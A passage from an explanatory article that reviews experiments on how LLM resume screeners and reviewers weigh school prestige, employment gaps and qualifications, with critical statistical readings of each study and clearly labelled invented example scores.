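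The hiring figure comes from roughly 110 pairs, ten for each model, so 10.9% is 12 flips. Basu and Chakraborty give a 95% interval of 6.4% to 18.1%. If the true rate were at their 5% noise floor, the chance of 12 or more flips would be

$$P(X\ge 12)=\sum_{k=12}^{110}\binom{110}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{110-k}\approx 0.9\%$$

That looks convincing for a single test, but it is one of thirty, covering three cues in each of ten fields. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction described earlier, the hiring result would just pass among the ten prestige tests, where its p-value can be at most 1%, but would fail among all thirty, where its limit is 0.5%.

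Both calculations treat the 110 pairs as independent, which they probably aren't. If the eleven models judged the same ten scenarios, two scenarios in which the credential was unusually prominent could have produced most of the flips. If answers to the same scenario have a correlation of 0.2, the 110 pairs carry about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 4% to 25%, which includes the noise floor.

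The comparison with names doesn't depend on the floor. Prestige flipped 12 hiring decisions, compared with three for names. If the two cues were equally influential, we would see a split at least this uneven about 3.5% of the time, again assuming independence. So prestige probably mattered more than names in these hiring scenarios, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Over all ten fields, prestige swaps flipped 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions, 6% of GPT-5.2's and 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, with about 100 pairs per model. Flip rates don't show which school the changed decisions favored, though it would be surprising if "State University" often beat MIT.

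Basu and Chakraborty used another model to check whether the models' explanations changed along with their decisions. In 24% of the prestige flips, the decision changed but the explanation stayed equivalent. In the rest, the model gave different reasons, and the researchers call these flips "reasoned". That label is generous, because a model can change its reasons to fit a decision that the school's name has already swayed.

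### University, country and journal

Replacing MIT with a university in Ecuador changes the country as well as the prestige. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tried to separate the two effects with factorial experiments. The experiments used 30 scenarios, six each for hiring research scientists, graduate admissions, business loans, health research grants and development proposals. Four small or older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, scored the candidates from 0 to 10.

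In the first experiment, only the candidate's name and university changed. MIT candidates averaged 7.76 and University of Guayaquil candidates 7.46, a gap of 0.30 with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.42. Candidates from two Latin American universities ranked above Guayaquil, in Chile and Colombia, averaged 7.57 and 7.58. Differences between Anglo, Latino and Arabic names were smaller and not significant.

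The next experiment varied both the school's prestige and its country. The schools included UNAM, the National Autonomous University of Mexico, and Framingham State, a little-known public university in Massachusetts.

| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| Well ranked | MIT, 7.758 | UNAM, 7.525 |
| Unranked | Framingham State, 7.467 | Guayaquil, 7.447 |

The effect of prestige is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.185 points. The effect of country is the left column minus the right, or 0.126. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters 1.5 times as much as country, but their data don't establish that. In a design with two rows and two columns, the difference between the two effects is simply UNAM's score minus Framingham State's:

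$$0.185-0.126\approx 7.525-7.467\approx 0.06$$

That gap, reported separately, has an interval of −0.07 to +0.19. In the hiring scenarios alone, country had a slightly larger effect (0.187) than prestige (0.160).

A simpler reading of the table is that the models gave higher scores to resumes that listed MIT. The other three universities are within 0.08 points of one another, and a single high score in a table like this produces both a row effect and a column effect. Another famous American university might also raise scores, but MIT is the only one in the experiment.

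The remaining experiment varied whether the candidate had published in *Nature* or in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small open-access journal. The paper discloses that Leyva-Vázquez is the smaller journal's editor-in-chief. Changing the journal changed scores by 1.94 points on average, compared with 0.34 for changing the university. All the experiments use the same 30 scenarios, so these scores are roughly comparable with those from the first experiment.

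| University | Journal not varied | *Nature* | *Neutrosophic Computing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | 7.76 | 7.97 | 6.23 |
| Guayaquil | 7.46 | 7.82 | 5.69 |

Most of the journal effect seems to be a penalty for the obscure journal, which lowered the MIT score by 1.5 points, while *Nature* raised it by only about 0.2. Some of that penalty may be justified, since a paper in *Nature* has passed a much stricter review.

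The university's effect depended on the journal. MIT's lead over Guayaquil was 0.15 points with a paper in *Nature* and 0.53 with one in the obscure journal. This could partly be a ceiling effect, as Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache acknowledge, because scores near 8 may have little room to rise. A sensible evaluator would also rely less on the school when there is stronger evidence. For ordinary resumes, the pattern suggests that school names would matter most for new graduates with little else to show, though no experiment here tested this by varying the length of the work history.

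### Manuscripts from Harvard and Bridgewater State

Peer review allows a cleaner test than hiring, because the reviewer has the whole paper to judge. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten recent research articles from the journal *PNAS* with invented authors. They placed each author at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities, Bridgewater State in Massachusetts and California State University, Stanislaus. Each public university is in the same state as Harvard or Stanford, which keeps geography roughly constant. For six of the ten papers, the model recognised the real authors, so the researchers altered titles and abstracts until it no longer did.

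They ran every combination of 40 names, four universities and ten papers 50 times for each of five prompts, which made 80,000 runs per prompt. That many runs let them detect very small effects. A little-known university lowered the score by about 1% when the model acted as editor and by 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. Reviewer rejections rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely significant (p = 0.045), and desk rejections hardly changed. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache overstate these results when they cite the work as showing "clear rejection penalties".

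Howell and colleagues point out that papers good enough for *PNAS* were unlikely to be rejected. A 1% loss could lead to more rejections among weaker papers. The loss could also vary more from paper to paper, but ten papers are too few to show this, however often the model reads them.

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) used papers closer to the borderline between acceptance and rejection. The researchers took 252 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, half of them accepted and half rejected. Nine models reviewed each paper with an author listed from one of eight highly ranked or eight lower-ranked universities. The researchers compared every score given with a highly ranked university to every score given with a lower-ranked one.

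They recorded the whole-number rating that each model gave and, for most models, also calculated a weighted rating from the probability the model assigned to each possible number:

$$\text{weighted rating}=\sum_{r=1}^{10} r\cdot P(r)$$

For example, a model might assign an 80% chance to a rating of 6 and a 20% chance to a 7, for a weighted rating of 6.20. If a better-known university raises the chance of a 7 to 25%, the weighted rating becomes 6.25, but the most likely rating is still 6. For accepted papers, the table shows the share of comparisons won by the stronger university, won by the weaker one, and tied.

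| Model | Whole-number rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3% / 1.5% / 94.2% | 68.6% / 26.6% / 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7% / 1.1% / 97.2% | 56.8% / 27.7% / 15.5% |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7% / 9.8% / 67.5% | 49.8% / 29.6% / 20.5% |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that safety training hides a strong preference that the weighted ratings expose, but rounding is enough to explain the pattern. A weighted "win" can be as small as 0.01 points, so 68.6% measures how often Ministral favoured the stronger university, not by how much. A consistent preference of a few hundredths of a point would rarely change a whole-number rating.

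Swapping the school's name can sometimes change a decision. QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of previously rejected papers to acceptance when the author came from a stronger university, and 17.5% when the author came from a weaker one. It moved 3.2% of accepted papers to rejection with the stronger university and 7.9% with the weaker one. The university's ranking therefore decided the outcome for four or five papers in every hundred.

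Country may explain some of this, because the researchers matched authors' names to the universities' countries. The weaker universities included Gondar in Ethiopia, and one Gemini review cited the University of Lagos as a possible sign of limited resources. Another model wrote, "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

Human reviewers may also favour famous authors and top universities when they can see authors' names, according to research reviewed in *Need or Reputation?* (2026), though the size of the effect varies by field. Howell and colleagues also cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for people at top-ranked institutions. None of these studies had people and models review the same papers.

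### What models write about graduates

Earlier work studied what models write about people, which is a poor guide to how models judge them. Ranjan and Gupta (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities*, asked GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet to invent 432 profiles of staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft. They report that four elite universities appeared 72.45% of the time, against 8.56% on LinkedIn. The 72.45% figure counts mentions, not people, and one profile can list Stanford for a bachelor's degree and MIT for a doctorate, which is how GPT-3.5 could reach 117%.

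Models can show much more bias when they write than when they judge. When Howell and colleagues had a model invent academic careers, it gave tenure to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. In the review experiment, an author's gender changed the scores and decisions by 0.3% or less, though the two experiments used different OpenAI models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) draws the same distinction for surnames that models link to elite universities.

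### An expert witness from Yale or Ohio State

Expert testimony is closer to a resume than a manuscript is, because the listener can't check the expert's work and has some reason to consider credentials. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave each model a court case in which an expert from either Yale or Ohio State testifies about a defendant's mental state, and had it rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10.

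| Model | Ohio State expert | Yale expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 | 3.7 | 0.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers. In the earlier research on people that Liu uses for comparison, the difference was about 1.5 points, but those participants read a different case.

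Each average comes from ten runs of a single vignette, and ratings for the same question ranged from 3 to 9. If a model's answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between two averages of ten would have a standard error of 0.67, which is larger than any difference in the table. All four differences are in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the school's name had no effect. So the effect is probably smaller than 1.5 points for these models, and it could be zero.

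### Is a selective school real evidence?

An employer might accept all these results and still defend the screener. If graduates of selective universities do better work on average, the few extra points the model gives them reflect a real difference.

Howell and colleagues reject this defence for manuscripts, arguing that the text was identical in every condition, so the affiliation carried no further information about the work. Their argument is strong when the model has the whole work to judge, but weaker for a resume, which condenses years of work into a page or two and leaves out most of what an employer wants to know. Random assignment makes the school uninformative within an experiment, but the school may still be informative among real applicants, and the prompt doesn't indicate which situation applies.

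The defence therefore needs data on performance. The obvious method is to compare how well employees from different schools do the job, after accounting for everything else on their resumes:

$$\text{performance}=\alpha+\gamma\,\text{school}+\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\text{rest of resume}+\varepsilon$$

If $\gamma$ is near zero, the school adds nothing. The employer can also compare $\gamma$ with the screener's weights. Whitlock's invented screener gave the famous university five points. If it gives two points for each year of payroll experience, the name counts as much as two and a half years of experience. The employer can check whether graduates of that university perform like people with that much more experience. They might in their first job but not ten years later, in which case a fixed bonus would be wrong for most applicants.

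Employers see performance only for people they hired, but they can partly work around this by comparing hires who scored near the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 75 and a famous university's name adds five points. A graduate of that university who scores 75 has other qualifications worth 70, while a graduate of an ordinary university with the same score has other qualifications worth 75. If both groups do the job equally well, five points was about right. If the famous university's graduates do worse, the bonus was too large, and if they do better, it was too small.

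Interviews and managers' ratings can both distort this test, because interviewers and managers may also favour the famous university, and interviewers may let its weaker candidates through. Counting payroll errors would be safer. A skills test that every applicant takes before screening would be better still, because it would also cover the people the employer rejects.

Few employers have enough staff to run such a test precisely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in performance, at the usual 5% significance level, an employer needs about 175 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes nearly 1,600 per group. A vendor that screens for many employers could collect that much data.

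## Employment gaps

The effect of an employment gap is harder to isolate than the effect of a school's name, which a researcher can change without altering the rest of the resume. Adding a gap means changing the dates of at least one job, which either shortens the applicant's experience or makes some of it older. A lower score may then reflect the gap, the lost experience or the age of the skills. Experiments with human employers have addressed parts of this problem. Few studies have tested gaps on LLM screeners, and the main one dates from 2023.

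### How long the applicant has been out of work

For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent 12,054 fictitious resumes to 3,040 openings in sales, customer service and clerical work in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. About a quarter of the applicants had a current job. The rest had been out of work for a random period of 1 to 36 months.

The callback rate fell by roughly 45%, from about 7% after one month of unemployment to 4% after eight, and then levelled off. Applicants who still had a job got fewer callbacks than those who had just lost one.

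The researchers created longer gaps by moving the last job's end date earlier, which also made that job shorter. The lost experience probably doesn't explain much of the fall in applicants' chances, because an applicant with a 36-month gap had about the same chances as one with an eight-month gap, despite having 28 months less in the last job.

Kroft and colleagues think employers treat a long search as a sign that other employers have already turned the applicant down. Their evidence is that callbacks fell faster with time out of work in cities with low unemployment, where a good applicant should find work quickly. If they are right, the same gap is stronger evidence of earlier rejections in a boom than in a recession, and a screener that deducts a fixed number of points for it leaves out the state of the job market, which human employers take into account.

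All these gaps were current, and employers seem to care much less about old ones. *Facilitating return to the labour market with a novel CV format intervention* (Nicks, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) reviews a Swedish experiment by Eriksson and Rooth in which nine months of current unemployment cut callbacks by about 20%, while past unemployment made no difference. Dana Whitlock's invented gap is an old one, like the past unemployment in that experiment.

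### Layoffs and childcare

The reason for a gap can matter as much as the gap. *Stay at home parents face a big job market penalty* (Weisshaar, 2018) describes an experiment with 3,374 job listings for five professional occupations in 50 American cities. All the applicants were parents with the same skills and work experience. Some had a job, some had been out of work for 18 months after a layoff, and some had been out of work for 18 months to look after their children. The table gives the callback rates.

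| Employment history | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Laid off | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| Left to care for children | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The laid-off and stay-at-home applicants differed only in the reason they gave for not working, so lost experience and outdated skills cannot explain why the stay-at-home parents got about half as many callbacks. In a separate survey experiment, respondents considered both groups less capable than employed applicants, but they also considered the stay-at-home parents less reliable and much less committed to work, which may explain the difference in callbacks.

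Nicks and colleagues found no such effect in Britain. They applied to 9,022 vacancies in eight roles, from warehouse operative to finance manager, mostly before the pandemic. The applicant was always "Sarah Smith", a mother with nine years of experience. Saying that she had spent a gap of two and a half years caring for children, rather than leaving it unexplained, changed the callback rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

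The two results are easier to reconcile given how the studies differed. Weisshaar compared gaps explained by childcare with gaps explained by a layoff, whereas Nicks and colleagues compared gaps explained by childcare with unexplained gaps. Every version of the British applications also showed that Smith had children, so employers could have guessed the reason for an unexplained gap. The studies also covered different countries, occupations and gap lengths.

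### Years of experience in place of dates

The British experiment also tested a resume layout that gave the length of each job, such as "4 years", instead of its dates. With this layout, an employer can't tell whether the last job just ended or ended two and a half years ago.

| Resume | Callback rate |
|---|---|
| Dates, with an unexplained gap | 32.9% |
| Dates, with no gap | 35.0% |
| Years in each job, no dates | 37.7% |

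The penalty for the gap itself was about two points, which is not statistically significant. The 95% interval is roughly −0.7 to +4.7 points, so the true relative penalty could be as high as about 13%, still far below the penalties in the American experiments. Nicks and colleagues suggest that the penalty may look too small because Smith was about to move from Nottingham, and employers may have worried that an applicant with a job there would start late or never arrive.

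For an applicant with a gap, switching to the years format was worth 4.8 points. Two of those correspond to hiding the gap. The other 2.8 are an advantage over a dated resume with no gap at all, so they must come from something else. (This part is less secure. The researchers give a p-value of 0.051 for it, or 0.102 after correcting for multiple comparisons.)

*Reducing discrimination against job seekers with and without employment gaps*, by Kristal, Nicks and colleagues, describes the same experiment and adds online tests that suggest an explanation. In one test, 761 people in Britain rated applicants who had ten years of experience and no gap. Those who saw the years format were more willing to advance the applicants, by about two points on a 100-point scale. They also remembered 9.4 years of experience on average, compared with 8.4 among those who saw dates. The format apparently helps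 people notice experience that they would otherwise have to add up.

The effect of a gap depends partly on layout, but most of this layout's benefit may have little to do with gaps. The benefit might not carry over to LLM screeners, because a model doesn't skim a resume in a few seconds as a busy recruiter does, and it might treat missing dates as an omission.

### The 2023 audit of parental gaps

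The main test of how language models treat employment gaps comes from New York University. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked GPT-3.5, Bard and Claude to match resumes to job categories. According to NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), the researchers started with 2,484 anonymised resumes from LiveCareer and first used the 334 from information technology, teaching and construction. They later tested Bard and Claude on all 24 categories.

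The researchers added wording about time away from work for parental duties to some resumes. Other versions signalled race, gender, pregnancy or political affiliation. The model then had to answer yes or no when asked whether a resume belonged to a given category, such as teaching. The dataset records the correct category, so the researchers could count errors. If a model recognises 90 of 100 teachers from their original resumes but only 80 once the resumes mention parental leave, its true positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.80, even though all 100 applicants are still teachers.

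Parental employment gaps biased the resume matching, but race and gender did not. Claude made the most errors in response to these gaps, GPT-3.5 made fewer, and Bard was consistent across all the cues. The size of the effect is unclear because NYU Tandon calls it "pronounced" but gives no error rates, and the abstract by Veldanda and colleagues names only pregnancy and political affiliation as cues on which the models differed.

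The task also differs from screening. Deciding whether someone is a teacher is much easier than deciding which of two teachers to interview. A model that fails at the easier task because of a sentence about parental leave has a serious problem, but a model that passes could still deduct points for the gap when it scores candidates. Some of the errors put resumes in a category where they didn't belong, which doesn't penalize the applicant.

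The experiment also does not show whether the models reacted to time away from work or to the mention of parenthood. The researchers examined a smaller open model, Alpaca, with a technique that brings out differences between its answers to two versions of an input. One of its reasons for rejecting an applicant was that information about maternity leave was "not relevant to the job and could be seen as a liability". This reason concerns the mention of leave rather than the gap itself, so it might not have been given for an applicant who left the same gap unexplained.

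All these models are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to current ones. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models released over three years and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between generations. The treatment of gaps could have changed just as much. Recent audits of that size concentrate on race and gender, and few, if any, have tested how a current model's score changes when only the gap in a resume changes.

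### What ten models say about candidates with gaps

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with the claim that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as candidates without one. Other prompts used the opposite claim, that candidates with a gap do not perform as well. The researchers presented each claim in twelve languages, with 30 variations of the surrounding instructions, which gave 720 answers per model.

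"Strongly agree" counts as +2, "agree" as +1, a neutral answer or refusal as 0, "disagree" as −1 and "strongly disagree" as −2. If $a$ is a model's average answer to the favourable claim and $b$ its average answer to the unfavourable one, then its overall lean is

$$\mu = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

The subtraction removes any general tendency to agree. A model that agreed with every claim would have $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so its lean would be zero.

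| Model | "As well" ($a$) | "Not as well" ($b$) | Lean ($\mu$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +1.71 | −1.85 | +1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.35 | −1.73 | +1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.86 | −1.12 | +0.99 |
| Mistral Large | +0.85 | −1.03 | +0.94 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.61 | −1.05 | +0.83 |
| MiMo V2 Flash | +0.47 | −0.88 | +0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.21 | −1.27 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.50 | −0.35 | +0.42 |
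| GLM-4.7 Flash | −0.01 | −0.78 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.10 | −0.78 | +0.34 |

All ten models leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps perform as well as those without. GPT-5.2's answers firmly supported this view under both framings. DeepSeek V3.2 tended to reject both the favourable claim and its denial. Its answers averaged −0.44 across the two, so its tendency to disagree with either claim was stronger than its lean of 0.34 towards candidates with gaps. DeepSeek would have looked neutral if tested only on the favourable claim, and like a clear supporter of these candidates if tested only on the unfavourable one.

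The 720 answers are weaker evidence than 720 independent answers would be, because they are variations on 24 questions, two in each language, and the researchers set the temperature to zero. Each claim also came with a brief justification, which may have influenced the answers. But the average answer leaned the same way in all twelve languages, so the finding doesn't depend on one awkward translation.

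Guey and colleagues don't call the models' preference a bias, because they know of no study establishing whether people with gaps perform as well once hired.

The position also doesn't show how a model would score a resume. A model can state that people with gaps perform as well on average and still give Whitlock fewer points for having a year less of payroll work. The claim doesn't specify whether the two candidates have equal experience, so the answer depends on what the model assumes. The question also names the gap and invites a considered, perhaps socially approved, answer, while a screener's prompt asks for a score that the gap and dozens of other details might affect.

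People's stated views can also fail to predict their behaviour. Nicks and colleagues note that human-resources professionals say in interviews that they prefer applicants to explain a gap, yet explaining it did not increase callbacks. The models' views on gender in *BiasLab*, however, did match their behaviour in some earlier resume tests. In *BiasLab* the models leaned towards female managers, and Guey and colleagues cite an experiment in which all 22 models favoured candidates with women's names.

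Researchers could easily check this directly by having the same ten models score resumes with and without gaps, then seeing whether the models with the strongest lean deduct the fewest points. With only ten models, the correlation would have to be at least 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the check could detect only a fairly strong correlation.

### Separating the gap from lost experience

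In the invented example at the start, Whitlock's score fell from 78 to 70 when the job at Benning Dairy ended a year early. That version had a gap, but it also had 84 months of experience instead of 96 (counting to the end of May 2026), and screeners have good reason to mark down candidates with too little experience. Four new versions of the resume, each with 33 months at Benning Dairy and 63 at Harlow Freight, can separate the possible causes.

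| Version | Benning Dairy | Harlow Freight | Stated reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. No gap | June 2018 to February 2021 | March 2021 to present | None | 78 |
| B. Past gap | June 2017 to February 2020 | March 2021 to present | None | 72 |
| C. Current gap | June 2017 to February 2020 | March 2020 to May 2025 | None | 67 |
| D. Current gap, explained | June 2017 to February 2020 | March 2020 to May 2025 | Full-time care of a child | 69 |

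These scores are also invented. A and B have the same total experience and the same current job, so the six-point difference between them is due to a past gap. The earlier version of the resume scored 70, two points below B, and differs from B only in a shorter job at Benning Dairy and a later graduation. So about six points of the original eight-point loss were due to the gap and two to the missing year.

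B and C have the same total experience and a gap of the same length, but in C the gap comes last. C scores five points lower because the candidate is out of work now and their payroll skills are a year out of date. C and D differ only in the explanation, which accounts for two points here.

An employer would have to justify each difference separately. A and B both far exceed the posting's three years of payroll work, so the six points between them are hard to justify. The employer could defend some of the five points between B and C if payroll tax rules had changed during the past year. To defend the two points for an explanation, the employer would need evidence that people who explain a gap do better work than people who don't.

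Whitlock still appears a year older in B than in A. The researcher can't remove this difference without creating another, because

$$\text{time since first job} = \text{time in work} + \text{time out of work}$$

If the gap grows and the experience stays the same, the career must get longer, so the candidate looks older. A regression can't separate gap, experience and career length either, since any two of them determine the third. The researcher has to assume that one of them doesn't matter. For a one-year gap, the safest choice is to ignore the extra year of apparent age, but that would be much less safe for a ten-year gap.

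The explanation in D also needs a control, because any extra line might change the score. Weisshaar's design suggests comparing two reasons of similar length, such as childcare and a layoff. Versions that differ only in employment dates, like the two CVs in *Inferring incompetence from employment status* (an experiment with people), still need planning. The dates determine how long a job lasted and how recent it is, as well as whether there is a gap.

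By the earlier noise estimate, measuring each difference to within a point takes about 200 base resumes, or 800 requests for the four versions.

The researcher can use the years format to check for noise. Replacing the dates in A, B and C with the time spent in each job and omitting the graduation year makes the three resumes identical, so any difference between their scores must be random. An employer could use the same format for every applicant to prevent a screener from penalising gaps. But the screener would then be unable to tell that the applicant in C had been away from payroll work for a year, which matters if the job depends on knowing the latest tax rules.

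## How much surface features weigh beside qualifications

Whether a penalty of a few points for an employment gap is large depends on how many points the same screener gives for a year of experience. Factorial experiments allow that comparison because they vary several attributes independently and estimate a weight for each. In one experiment with profiles of freelance web developers, qualifications counted far more than cues such as the applicant's name or former employer. Most of this difference came from candidates who failed a requirement, and it nearly disappeared among candidates who met every requirement.

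### The weights on a freelance marketplace

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for Malt, a freelance marketplace that employs them and uses that model. They built 10,800 profiles of web developers and 16 project briefs, and had the model rate every pairing, 172,800 in all. The score was the chance that the client would hire the freelancer, from 0 to 10. Every brief asked for at least five years of experience, a rate of €400 a day, and JavaScript with a tool called Node.js. (The attribute values they list would actually combine into 21,600 profiles, so one attribute presumably varied less than the list suggests.)

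They set the temperature to zero and scored each pairing three times. The score changed between runs for only 2.48% of pairings, and never by more than a point, so noise is a much smaller problem here than in Kinsky's test of HackerRank's agent.

The table gives the weights relative to an ideal candidate, who matches the brief, has a master's degree and a strong reputation on the platform, and has worked for a large company. An asterisk marks a weight that is not clearly different from zero.

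| Change from the ideal candidate | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience instead of five | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills (Angular instead of Node.js) | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the client wants someone on site | −0.5 |
| Related skills (NestJS instead of Node.js) | −0.3 |
| Nine years of experience instead of five | +0.07 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
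| Small former employer instead of a large one | −0.04 |
| Woman's name | +0.002\* |
| Arabic man's name | +0.001\* |

The model also deducted 0.3 to 0.6 points when the freelancer's daily rate differed from the client's, even when the freelancer charged less. In one explanation, it wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile explicitly listed the freelancer's experience.

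### How to read a weight

In a full factorial design, every profile with a bachelor's degree has a twin that has a master's and is otherwise identical. All the other attributes are equally common in both groups, so their effects cancel, and the weight is simply the difference between two average scores:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{degree}} = \bar{s}_{\text{bachelor's}} - \bar{s}_{\text{master's}} = -0.06$$

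The same average would result if 12% of the candidates with a bachelor's degree lost half a point and the rest lost nothing.

Dropping from five years of experience to one weighed almost 40 times as much as a master's degree, partly because of the study's design. The drop broke an explicit requirement, while no brief asked for a master's degree.

The weights together explain 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, a method that can capture interactions between attributes, explains 93%, so the model behaved almost as if it were adding up points. But most of that 90% comes from experience. A third of the profiles had only one year, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. From the published weights, the variance due to experience is about 1.16, so its share is

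$$\frac{1.16}{1.3^2} \approx 69\%$$

The same calculation gives the degree a share of 0.05%. The 10% that the equation leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, roughly seven times the weight of the degree. The equation can therefore fit very well overall and still poorly predict how a small cue affects a particular candidate.

In the table, nine years of experience, four more than the brief requires, adds only 0.07 points. Among developers who all have five years, a master's degree therefore counts for nearly as much as four more years of work. The degree's effect looks negligible only next to the penalty for failing a requirement.

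### School names and rankings

Hoffmann and colleagues did not vary school names, employment gaps or layout, although their sample profile lists INSA Lyon, a French engineering school. Of the attributes they did vary, the former employer's size comes closest to a prestige cue.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache did test school names on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also on a scale of 0 to 10. Averaged over their 30 scenarios, it scored MIT candidates 0.28 points above candidates from Framingham State. If that difference carried over to Malt, the school name would make up for having related skills instead of the exact ones, and would add four times as many points as four surplus years of experience. The comparison is rough because the prompts and languages differ and only six of the 30 scenarios involve hiring.

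The weights also changed when Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank three profiles at a time. Skills became by far the most important attribute. Experience and reputation counted for less, and names, degrees and former employers counted for more. The researchers suggest that these last three attributes help the model separate otherwise similar candidates. They report only each attribute's share of the total weight, so readers can't tell how many places in the ranking a degree was worth. The ranking prompt they print is identical to the scoring prompt, so it is unclear what instructions the model was given for ranking.

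The researchers repeated the scoring experiment with writers of search-optimised web content. Skills mattered more than they did for developers, and women's names lowered the score. The weights in the table therefore describe one model judging one occupation, and they may not apply to others, such as payroll specialists.

### Other factorial experiments

Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, tested 18 newer models on an applicant for operations manager, varying gender, race, age, citizenship and whether the applicant had a degree. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, from 0 to 100. Having a degree added 2.13 points on average, compared with 1.14 for being Black and 0.37 for being a woman. The effect of a degree was positive in all 18 models.

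The degree might have mattered more for a weaker applicant. This one had eight years of relevant experience and every essential skill, and the average rating was 94.7, with 14% of ratings at the maximum. Experience and skills never varied, so the experiment can't show how many years of work a degree is worth. It also can't show the effect of employment gaps, because every profile stated that the applicant had "no unexplained employment gaps".

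Small effects can add up. Black women with degrees scored 3.66 points above White men without them, almost exactly the sum of the separate effects of race, gender and degree (3.64). If penalties for layout, school and employment gaps also add up, an applicant with all three could lose a noticeable number of points even though each penalty is minor, but nobody seems to have tested that combination.

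In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 20 chat models choose between two resumes that differed in both qualifications and demographics. Each model made 70,800 comparisons across 177 occupations. The effects of gender and race were small. Being a woman helped about as much as one more year of education, and being Black helped about as much as eight more months. Disclosing a disability lowered the selection rate by 6%.

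The same method would work for school names and gaps, but Wang and colleagues varied neither. No published factorial experiment on LLM screeners appears to vary an employment gap alongside qualifications. Researchers have studied school names more, and the education weights that Iso and colleagues found in the later models are about as small as the degree weight at Malt.

### How often models find the better candidate

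Castleman and colleagues tested whether the screener picks the right person, which weights alone don't show. They used the resumes described earlier, in pairs that differ by one, two or three relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set, in case a model did better on resumes it had written, but neither clearly did. The researchers discarded pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters.

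The next table shows criterion validity, averaged over the two sets. The last column shows how often the model declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers when given the original prompt, a version rephrased by a model, and a version rephrased by a person.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 98% | 99% | 95%, 72%, 85% |
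| GPT-5 | 87% | 96% | 99% | 98%, 88%, 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 95% | 98% | 99%, 95%, 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 93% | 97% | 75%, 84%, 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 95% | 98% | 37%, 33%, 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 89% | 93% | 90%, 70%, 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 76% | 77% | 18%, 2%, 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55% | 82% | 92% | 72%, 79%, 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 72% | 82% | 96%, 96%, 92% |

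Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average of 0.96, but it still missed a tenth of the differences when the candidates differed by only one qualification. For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, at least 84% of the errors were abstentions, in which the model called the candidates equal rather than choosing the weaker one. Claude chose the weaker candidate in about 7% of its errors, or roughly 0.3% of all pairs.

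Castleman and colleagues describe one pair of resumes in which the stronger one listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other had "no education listed". Seven of eight models declined to choose between them. That answer is easy to defend because the posting accepted equivalent experience in place of a degree. The result also suggests that a famous school doesn't always sway a model that can call a tie.

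Where a qualification appears in a resume may also matter. When the extra qualification appeared only in the opening summary, criterion validity averaged about 0.66, compared with 0.83 when it appeared in the body. Only 28 comparisons placed it in the summary alone, and almost all of them involved soft skills such as curiosity, which models also missed somewhat more often elsewhere. But soft skills overall had a validity of 0.81, so the type of skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

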